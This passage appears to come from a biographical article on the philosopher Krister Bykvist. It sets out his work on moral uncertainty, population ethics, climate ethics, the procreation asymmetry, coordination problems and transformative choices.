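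In one of the book's examples, a judge is confident that a defendant is innocent, but a crowd will riot and kill people if she acquits him. She can convict him (A), call for a retrial (B) or acquit him (C). Suppose she has a credence of 0.4 in a theory that ranks them A, B, C, 0.35 in one that ranks them B, C, A, and 0.25 in one that ranks them C, B, A. The scores are:

- A: 0.4 × 2 + 0.35 × (−2) + 0.25 × (−2) = −0.4
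- B: 0.4 × 0 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.7
- C: 0.4 × (−2) + 0.35 × 0 + 0.25 × 2 = −0.3

She should call for a retrial because every theory ranks it first or second, even though the most likely theory favours conviction.

Many voting theorists prefer Condorcet methods, which elect any option that beats each of the others in a head-to-head vote. The retrial would win on these methods too. But the book argues that, unlike the Borda rule, they can respond perversely when our credences change. In a military example with five theories and four options, one such method initially selects option D. The commander then becomes more confident in a theory that ranks D above B, yet the method switches from D to B.

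The Borda rule has other problems, though. Suppose you can stop a runaway train from killing five people by flicking a switch, which kills one person, or by pushing a large man onto the track. With the credences in the book's example, you should flick the switch under the Borda rule. But if the switch can go either left or right, with the same result, there are two ways of flicking it, and under the rule you should do nothing. The book's solution is to give each option a size and split the original option's size between the two ways of flicking the switch, so that the scores stay the same.

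Tarsney (2019) doubts there is any natural way to assign such sizes without making the answer depend on irrelevant facts about the situation. He also objects that the Borda rule implicitly treats rankings as if they came with numbers, and he proposes a Condorcet method instead.

Removing an option can also change the result. Jason is choosing among three job applicants, A, B and C. He has 30% credence in a view that ranks them A, B, C; 30% in one that ranks them B, C, A; and 40% in one that ranks them C, A, B. The Borda rule selects C. If A withdraws, the rule selects B, although nothing about B or C has changed. MacAskill and colleagues aren't sure how serious this is. They could avoid it by scoring each option against every conceivable option, but then nobody could work out the scores.

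### Comparing the stakes

Utilitarianism and prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, show how hard it is to compare stakes across theories. Both imply that saving two similar people is twice as good as saving one, so we might use the value of saving the second person as a common unit. Suppose each person would gain nine years, and that the prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length. Saving a 16-year-old is then worth 9 to the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian. Saving a 64-year-old is still worth 9 to the utilitarian, but only about 0.5 to the prioritarian. So the rate for converting one theory's values into the other's depends on whom we save.

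Brian Hedden found a similar problem in population ethics, where Bykvist has since written a chapter on evaluative uncertainty. Suppose we could increase the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion by halving average happiness. If we treat one unit of average happiness as equal in value to one unit of total happiness, we should make this change unless we are more than 99.99999999% sure that only the average matters.

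The book allows that some theories can be compared. For example, if two kinds of utilitarianism agree about humans and disagree only about whether animals count, it is natural to assume that saving a human life matters equally on both.

Where no comparison is possible, Ted Lockhart had suggested treating the best option as equally good on every theory, and the worst as equally bad. The book objects that this gives too much influence to theories that sort actions into just two groups. Imagine someone with 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism on which the worst possible act is forcing ten billion people to live in agony, and 1% in a theory on which every lie is absolutely wrong. If we apply Lockhart's method to all possible choices, a lie on the second theory is as bad as that agony on the first. On this method, then, the person shouldn't lie to a murderer at the door, even to save their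 family.

The book's alternative is to equalise the variance, a standard measure of how spread out a set of numbers is. For each theory, we subtract the average choiceworthiness of the options and divide by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. The table applies this to one of the book's examples, with a credence of 0.5 in each theory:

| Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 1, adjusted | Theory 2, adjusted | Expected value, adjusted |
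|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0.82 | −1.41 | −0.30 |
| B | 9 | 90 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| C | 0 | 100 | −1.41 | 0.82 | −0.30 |

With the original numbers, C would beat B by 50 to 49.5, but only because the second theory's numbers happen to be bigger. All three options would tie under the Borda rule, which doesn't take into account that B is nearly the best option on both theories. After the adjustment, B wins easily.

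The argument for using variance is that it gives equally likely theories "equal say". A theory that rates all options the same has no influence on what we should do. MacAskill and colleagues measure a theory's influence by its distance from such a theory, which corresponds to the standard deviation. Sepielli had objected to Lockhart that a theory, unlike a person, can't be treated unfairly. MacAskill and colleagues agree. They use equal variance only to avoid favouring one theory when there is no fact about which has the higher stakes, and don't claim that it shows how much is really at stake. When some theories only rank the options, MacAskill and colleagues "very tentatively" suggest adjusting the Borda scores in the same way and including them in the calculation.

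Rosenqvist admires the book but asks whether all this is necessary. Suppose someone tells you that humans and animals should sometimes be treated differently, depending on the context. You can't use this to decide anything, so you should either find out more or ignore it. He suggests a similar response to theories that only rank options, which is to ask their supporters to revise them until they fit the formula. This would also keep the rule simpler and easier to apply.

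MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord would presumably reply that a rule should use all the information a theory supplies without demanding more. The comparison also seems unfair to rankings, because the vague remark about animals doesn't settle any choice, while Kant's ranking is enough to settle that we should lie rather than murder. And if Kantians think there is no fact about how much worse murder is, adding a number would turn their theory into a different one. Rosenqvist's point about simplicity is harder to answer, since the full method requires people to assign sizes to their options and calculate variances before they can act.

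## Stockholm since 2013: population ethics, climate ethics and present roles

Bykvist still held both of his Stockholm posts in December 2026. He works part-time at the Institute for Futures Studies, an independent research foundation that relies on government money and outside grants. Its researchers include philosophers, sociologists, psychologists, mathematicians and linguists. Its director, Gustaf Arrhenius, is a professor in Bykvist's university department and disagrees with him about whether existing can be better for someone than never existing. According to Bykvist's institute page, the pandemic also got him interested in who should have the authority to decide difficult trade-offs between values, and in the role of models in political decisions.

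He also leads a graduate school called Norms and Normativity, which Stockholm runs with Uppsala and Gothenburg. In *New research school on norms and normativity* (2023), Uppsala University advertised nine doctoral positions for that autumn, three of them at Uppsala. Stockholm University's *About the research school* explains that the universities collaborate because even large departments were struggling to support more than two doctoral students in practical philosophy. The three departments share teaching and supervision, with funding from the Swedish Research Council. Bykvist coordinates the ethics teaching with Erik Carlson of Uppsala. He also helps supervise Max McLoughlin, who, according to Stockholm University's *Contact* page for the school, studies moral theories that recommend their own removal from our thinking. Uppsala University's *Research projects* dates the collaboration to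 2022–2025, but Bykvist's profile still listed the school among his current duties in December 2026.

### The climate programme

Climate policy affects who will exist as well as how well they will live. If a country bans petrol cars, people will live in different places, meet different partners and have different children. After a century or so, perhaps nobody alive would have existed without the ban. If the country instead does nothing, and future people have lives only just worth living, it seems to have done something wrong. But it is hard to say that it harmed them, because otherwise they wouldn't have existed. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

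From 2018 to 2024 Arrhenius led a research programme on such questions, Climate Ethics and Future Generations, with Bykvist and the political scientist Göran Duus-Otterström as co-leaders. The foundation Riksbankens Jubileumsfond gave it SEK 40,930,000. According to Arrhenius's final report, on the foundation's page *Climate ethics and future generations* (2017), the programme had 33 core researchers and produced 231 articles, 70 chapters and eleven books, including *Moral Uncertainty*. It also led to nineteen further projects.

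Much of the philosophical work concerned paradoxes like this one, also from Parfit. Take a world of 10 billion people, each with a well-being of 100. Suppose we raise them all to 101 and add another 10 billion people at 10. The result seems at least as good, since nobody loses and the new people have lives worth living. But it would be better still if all 20 billion were at 60, because there would be more well-being and no inequality. So 20 billion people at 60 are better than 10 billion at 100. If we repeat these steps, we end up preferring an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living to a smaller one whose lives are excellent. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Later philosophers proved impossibility theorems, which show that no theory can satisfy all the conditions on certain lists, although each condition seems obviously right.

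Arrhenius reports that most of the programme's results on these theorems were negative. Bringing in risk and uncertainty doesn't help and even produces new impossibilities. The paradoxes can disappear if we have only a few options to choose from, but then somebody has to justify excluding the others.

Bykvist tried another approach in "Escaping the Impossibility Theorems in Population Ethics", which appeared in the programme's last collection of preprints. The theorems assume that a theory either satisfies a condition or doesn't. Bykvist proposes that it can satisfy one to a greater or lesser degree, so that some theories come closer than others to what we want. As the editors, Mosquera and Torpman (2024), explain in *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations Vol. 6*, he uses the Kemeny measure for this. It normally counts the pairs of items that two rankings put in a different order.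 For example, the rankings A, B, C and A, C, B differ on one pair, while A, B, C and C, B, A differ on all three. Counting pairs seems too crude by itself, though, because ranking a world of torture above a world of bliss is a much worse mistake than misplacing two similar populations.

The programme also ran surveys in Sweden, Spain, China and Korea, and Bykvist co-authored a paper on public attitudes to policies for future generations. People cared about future generations and didn't discount well-being just because it lay in the future, but many doubted that governments would carry out policies meant to help. Trust in politics affected people's willingness to make sacrifices more than their level of concern did.

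### The Handbook

Arrhenius, Bykvist, Tim Campbell and Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, all then at the Institute for Futures Studies, edited *The Oxford Handbook of Population Ethics* (2022). Part I covers possible ways out of the paradoxes of population ethics, Part II covers challenges to the assumptions behind them, and Part III applies population ethics to practical questions. In an interview with the institute about the book, Finneron-Burns cites Julia Mosquera's chapter on disability as an example of how the non-identity problem bears on a subject where readers might not expect it. In another chapter, Sarah Conly argues that states may sometimes take measures to stop people having many children.

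Bykvist's own chapter, "Evaluative Uncertainty and Population Ethics", is in Part II. Evaluative uncertainty is uncertainty about how good or bad outcomes are, even when we know what they will be. It is hard to avoid in population ethics, since the impossibility theorems give us a reason to doubt every theory. Bykvist had raised the general problem in *Evaluative uncertainty, environmental ethics, and consequentialism* (2013). One example is deciding what to do if we take the risk of human extinction seriously but aren't sure how bad extinction would be. Some philosophers think consequentialists can handle such cases only if what we ought to do depends on our evidence about value. In *Consequentialism, ignorance, and uncertainty* (2020), Bykvist treats evaluative uncertainty as half of a larger difficulty. Ordinary people know neither all the consequences of their actions nor how to assess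 them, so they rarely if ever know what consequentialism requires them to do.

The American philosopher Jeff McMahan also wrote a chapter for the Handbook, of which Bykvist was an editor. He has worked more closely with Campbell, with whom he and two others edited *Ethics and existence* (2022), a collection of twenty essays in Parfit's honour.

### Frick on creating happy people

Bykvist and Campbell had already argued, against Persson, that we can have a reason to create someone simply because that person would have a good life. Believers in the procreation asymmetry deny this, though they accept that we can have a reason not to create someone because that person would have a bad life. Johann Frick defended the asymmetry in his 2014 Harvard dissertation, *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, and in a 2020 paper.

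Bykvist and Campbell first criticised Frick's paper in Roussos and Bowman's *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations Vol. 4* (2021), a volume of the climate programme's preprints. They published a revised version of their criticism as *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry* (2025). They consider Frick's account more plausible than earlier ones, but think it assumes what it should explain.

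Frick starts from the idea that we have reason to make people happy for their own sake. If someone never exists, there is nobody for whose sake we could act, so we have no reason to create them. But the same argument seems to imply that we have no reason to avoid creating a miserable child, because if a couple decide not to have that child, there is nobody for whose sake they held back either.

Frick answers that the child needs to exist only in the outcome we are judging. A couple who remain childless can still have a reason, for the child's sake, against the outcome in which it exists and suffers. Bykvist and Campbell agree, since otherwise the couple would have a reason not to create the child only if they were going to create it. But they find nothing in Frick's paper to explain why the couple can have a reason for the sake of a miserable child who never exists, but not for the sake of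 a happy one.

Frick also compares having children to making promises. You shouldn't make a promise you can't keep, but you have no reason to make promises just to keep them. He admits that he needs a separate argument that we have no reason to create happy people before he can use this comparison. The idea about acting for people's sake was meant to be that argument, so if it fails, the comparison can't replace it.

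He then sums up his view in a principle about conditional reasons. We have a moral reason to see to it that, *if* we create someone, that person's life is worth living. The reason covers the whole conditional, so we can comply either by creating nobody or by creating someone with a good life. Frick adds two rules for drawing conclusions from reasons of this kind:

1. If you have reason to see to it that you do *q* if you do *p*, and you can't avoid doing *p*, then you have reason to do *q*.
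2. If you have reason to see to it that you do *q* if you do *p*, and you can't do *q*, then you have reason not to do *p*.

The second rule gives the first half of the asymmetry. If a couple's child would inevitably be miserable, they can't give it a life worth living, so they have reason not to create it. Bykvist and Campbell accept this step but say the rule should require only that the life be at least neutral, because as it stands it also counts against creating someone whose life would be exactly neutral.

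They think the second half doesn't follow. Frick points out that his principle gives us no reason to create a happy child, but we could still have such a reason, just as you can have a reason to visit your mother even though a law against theft doesn't give you one. Frick can't say that his principle gives the only reasons based on well-being, because he relies on others elsewhere. He could list all the reasons he accepts and declare the list complete, but he would then need to explain why it contains no reason to create happy people, which is the same asymmetry he set out to explain.

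Bykvist and Campbell also point out that a couple comply with the principle equally whether they have a happy child or no child. The reason to comply has to be strong, because Frick uses it to explain why creating misery is so objectionable. So the couple would have strong reason for what they did either way, as if they were choosing between two wonderful futures. Believers in the asymmetry don't think of having a happy child like that. Frick could avoid this by saying that we have reason to comply with the principle *rather than* break it. But a couple whose child is sure to be happy can't break it, so the principle wouldn't apply to them and couldn't show that they have no reason to have the child.

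In one version of the non-identity problem, a couple can have no child, a moderately happy child, or a different child who would be very happy. Most people think that if the couple has either child, it should be the very happy one, but this is hard to explain if happiness is no reason to create anyone. Frick replies that if we create someone, we have reason to want that life to go as well as possible in an absolute sense, and the very happy child's life would come closer to this.

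Bykvist and Campbell object that there may be no greatest possible happiness to come close to. They also consider a child whose life would be fantastic but could not be perfect. If we have reason to want any life we create to be perfect, reasoning like Frick's second rule implies that we have reason to want this child not to exist. Frick might say that we would have reason to be glad about either child, and gladder about the happier one. That explains the choice between the two children. But if the prospect of being glad can favour one child over another, it should also favour having a happy child over having none. This objection seems especially hard for Frick to answer, because his solution to one problem would undermine his solution to the other.

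Others have criticised the same defence. Aaron (2022), in *The Procreation Asymmetry Destabilized*, examined the comparison with promises. *Against Conditional Beneficence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Frick confuses two distinctions between kinds of reasons. Frick's supporters could reply that explanations have to stop somewhere, and that promises at least show that the asymmetry is not unique. That position would be reasonable, but more modest than Frick's.

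Campbell has also argued against a different defence, which holds that whether an act is permissible can depend on whether we perform it. In *The parent trap* (2025), Campbell and Kaczmarek argue that existing theories of this type can require people to create happy children, even when this would leave the parents worse off, merely because some impermissible option is available.

### Charlotte, Charles and Grumpy

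Bykvist (2024) reviewed M. A. Roberts's *The Existence Puzzles* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. Roberts, a philosopher who also took part in the climate programme, defends the asymmetry within a form of consequentialism. Roberts holds that a person's loss in an outcome matters morally only if that person exists in that outcome. On this view, the loss a miserable person suffers by existing counts, but the loss to a happy person who never exists doesn't.

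Suppose we can either not create Charlotte (A), create her with a happy life (B), or create her with a happier one (C). If creating happy people is neutral, A seems as good as B. But C is better than B, so C should also be better than A, which means creating happy people isn't neutral. Roberts avoids the contradiction by saying that B is worse than A, because in B Charlotte misses happiness she would have had in C. If she misses 30 units of happiness, B has a value of −30, while A and C both have a value of 0.

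Bykvist objects by changing A so that it also brings an unhappy child, Charles, into existence. If Charles's misery counts as −10, A is now worth −10 and is still better than B at −30. So an outcome in which a child suffers comes out better than one in which a child is happy. Bykvist expects Roberts would want to adjust Charles's number, but doesn't see how this could be done.

In his other main example, everyone in the future would be blissfully happy, but one living person, Grumpy, would be very slightly worse off if humanity continued. Nobody else alive today would be affected. Roberts's principles imply that we should let humanity die out painlessly, for Grumpy's sake. The example is a problem for Frick too. If the happiness of future people gives us no reason to create them, he needs some other reason to outweigh Grumpy's slight discomfort, such as the value of continuing human culture.

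Bykvist also returns to his old question of whether somebody who never exists can have a well-being of zero. Roberts compares having zero well-being to having zero sugar in the kitchen. Bykvist accepts zero in that sense, but he thinks it makes talk of "losses" misleading, because losing well-being means being worse off than you would otherwise have been. He doesn't claim that any rival view is free of problems, and writes that "we can only aim to minimize the pain" because of the impossibility theorems.

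### Harm that many people cause together

Bykvist leads *Ethics of coordination* (2023–2026), an Institute for Futures Studies project on what individuals should do on their own about climate change, and when individuals and states have a duty to coordinate with others. The debates about "flight shame" and "meat shame" raise one of the problems it covers. Millions of flights cause serious harm, but one passenger's share is minute, so consequentialists find it difficult to say what is wrong with taking the flight. The funder is again Riksbankens Jubileumsfond, with a grant of SEK 10,902,000 according to its page on *Ethics of coordination* (2022). The other members are Vuko Andrić, Andrea Asker, Mark Budolfson, Tim Campbell, Säde Hormio, Karsten Klint Jensen, David Lindqvist and Olle Torpman.

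The first collection of results, Campbell and Torpman's *Studies in the Ethics of Coordination and Climate Change Vol. 1* (2024), contains nine papers. Bykvist and Klint Jensen (2024) wrote one of them, *Having It Both Ways*, on a puzzle from the philosopher Donald Regan. Two people, Whiff and Poof, each have a button and can't influence each other. The numbers show how good the outcome is overall:

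| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff doesn't push | 0 | 6 |

If neither pushes, each has done the best they could given what the other did, because pushing alone would have reduced the value from 6 to 0. But if both had pushed, the value would have been 10. So people who each follow a theory that tells them to produce the best outcome they can may not produce the best outcome they could together.

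Bykvist and Klint Jensen argue that such cases really occur. Suppose two neighbouring countries face flooding from the same sea. The best result is for both to build seawalls, so that nobody has to move. The second best is for both to relocate their people. But if only one builds a wall, the water flows in through the other's coast, and the wall is useless. They also argue that the puzzle arises for non-utilitarians too, because the numbers could stand for any kind of moral value.

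Telling everyone to do their part in the best joint plan would require Whiff to push even if Poof wasn't going to, which could be a disaster in a serious case. Other philosophers add a duty to be cooperative, or to invite the other person to cooperate. Bykvist and Klint Jensen reply that this changes the example, since Whiff and Poof were supposed to have no influence on each other. Even in the changed example, an invitation that Poof would ignore does no good. And if persuading Poof itself reduces value, Whiff shouldn't do it when the loss is more than 4, because success would only raise the value from 6 to 10.

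This seems right about seawalls, where each country's decision makes a large difference to the flooding. It doesn't settle the question about flights, because one passenger makes almost no difference to the climate. Other papers in the volume address that question more directly. Hormio suggests looking at how people behave over time and whether that fits their values, rather than at single acts. Torpman argues that we can have reasons based on responsibility even when our acts make no difference to the outcome. Campbell and Patrick Kaczmarek reject the argument that having a child is often wrong because of the emissions it would cause.

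### Choices that change the chooser

Bykvist's newest project returns to the subject of his doctorate. The Swedish Research Council funds the project, *Transformative ethics*, which runs from 2025 to 2029 at the Institute for Futures Studies. The other members are Campbell, Mosquera, Anders Herlitz and H. Orri Stefánsson. The group held its second international workshop, also called *Transformative Ethics*, in June 2026, with guests including Katie Steele from Canberra and Richard Bradley and Anna Mahtani from London.

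The project's main example is a person who has been deaf since birth and could get a cochlear implant that would let them hear. They can't fully grasp beforehand what hearing would be like. The implant might also change what they want. They now see their deafness as an important part of who they are, but afterwards they might regret having been born deaf. Should they decide by their present preferences or the ones they would have afterwards?

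The changing preferences raise the same problem as the marriage case. On Bykvist's earlier view, the person should compare how much they would like each life while living it. We knew those numbers in the marriage case, but here the person has to estimate how much they would like a life with experiences they can't yet imagine. They could ask people who already have implants, but that would only tell them how much other people like hearing.
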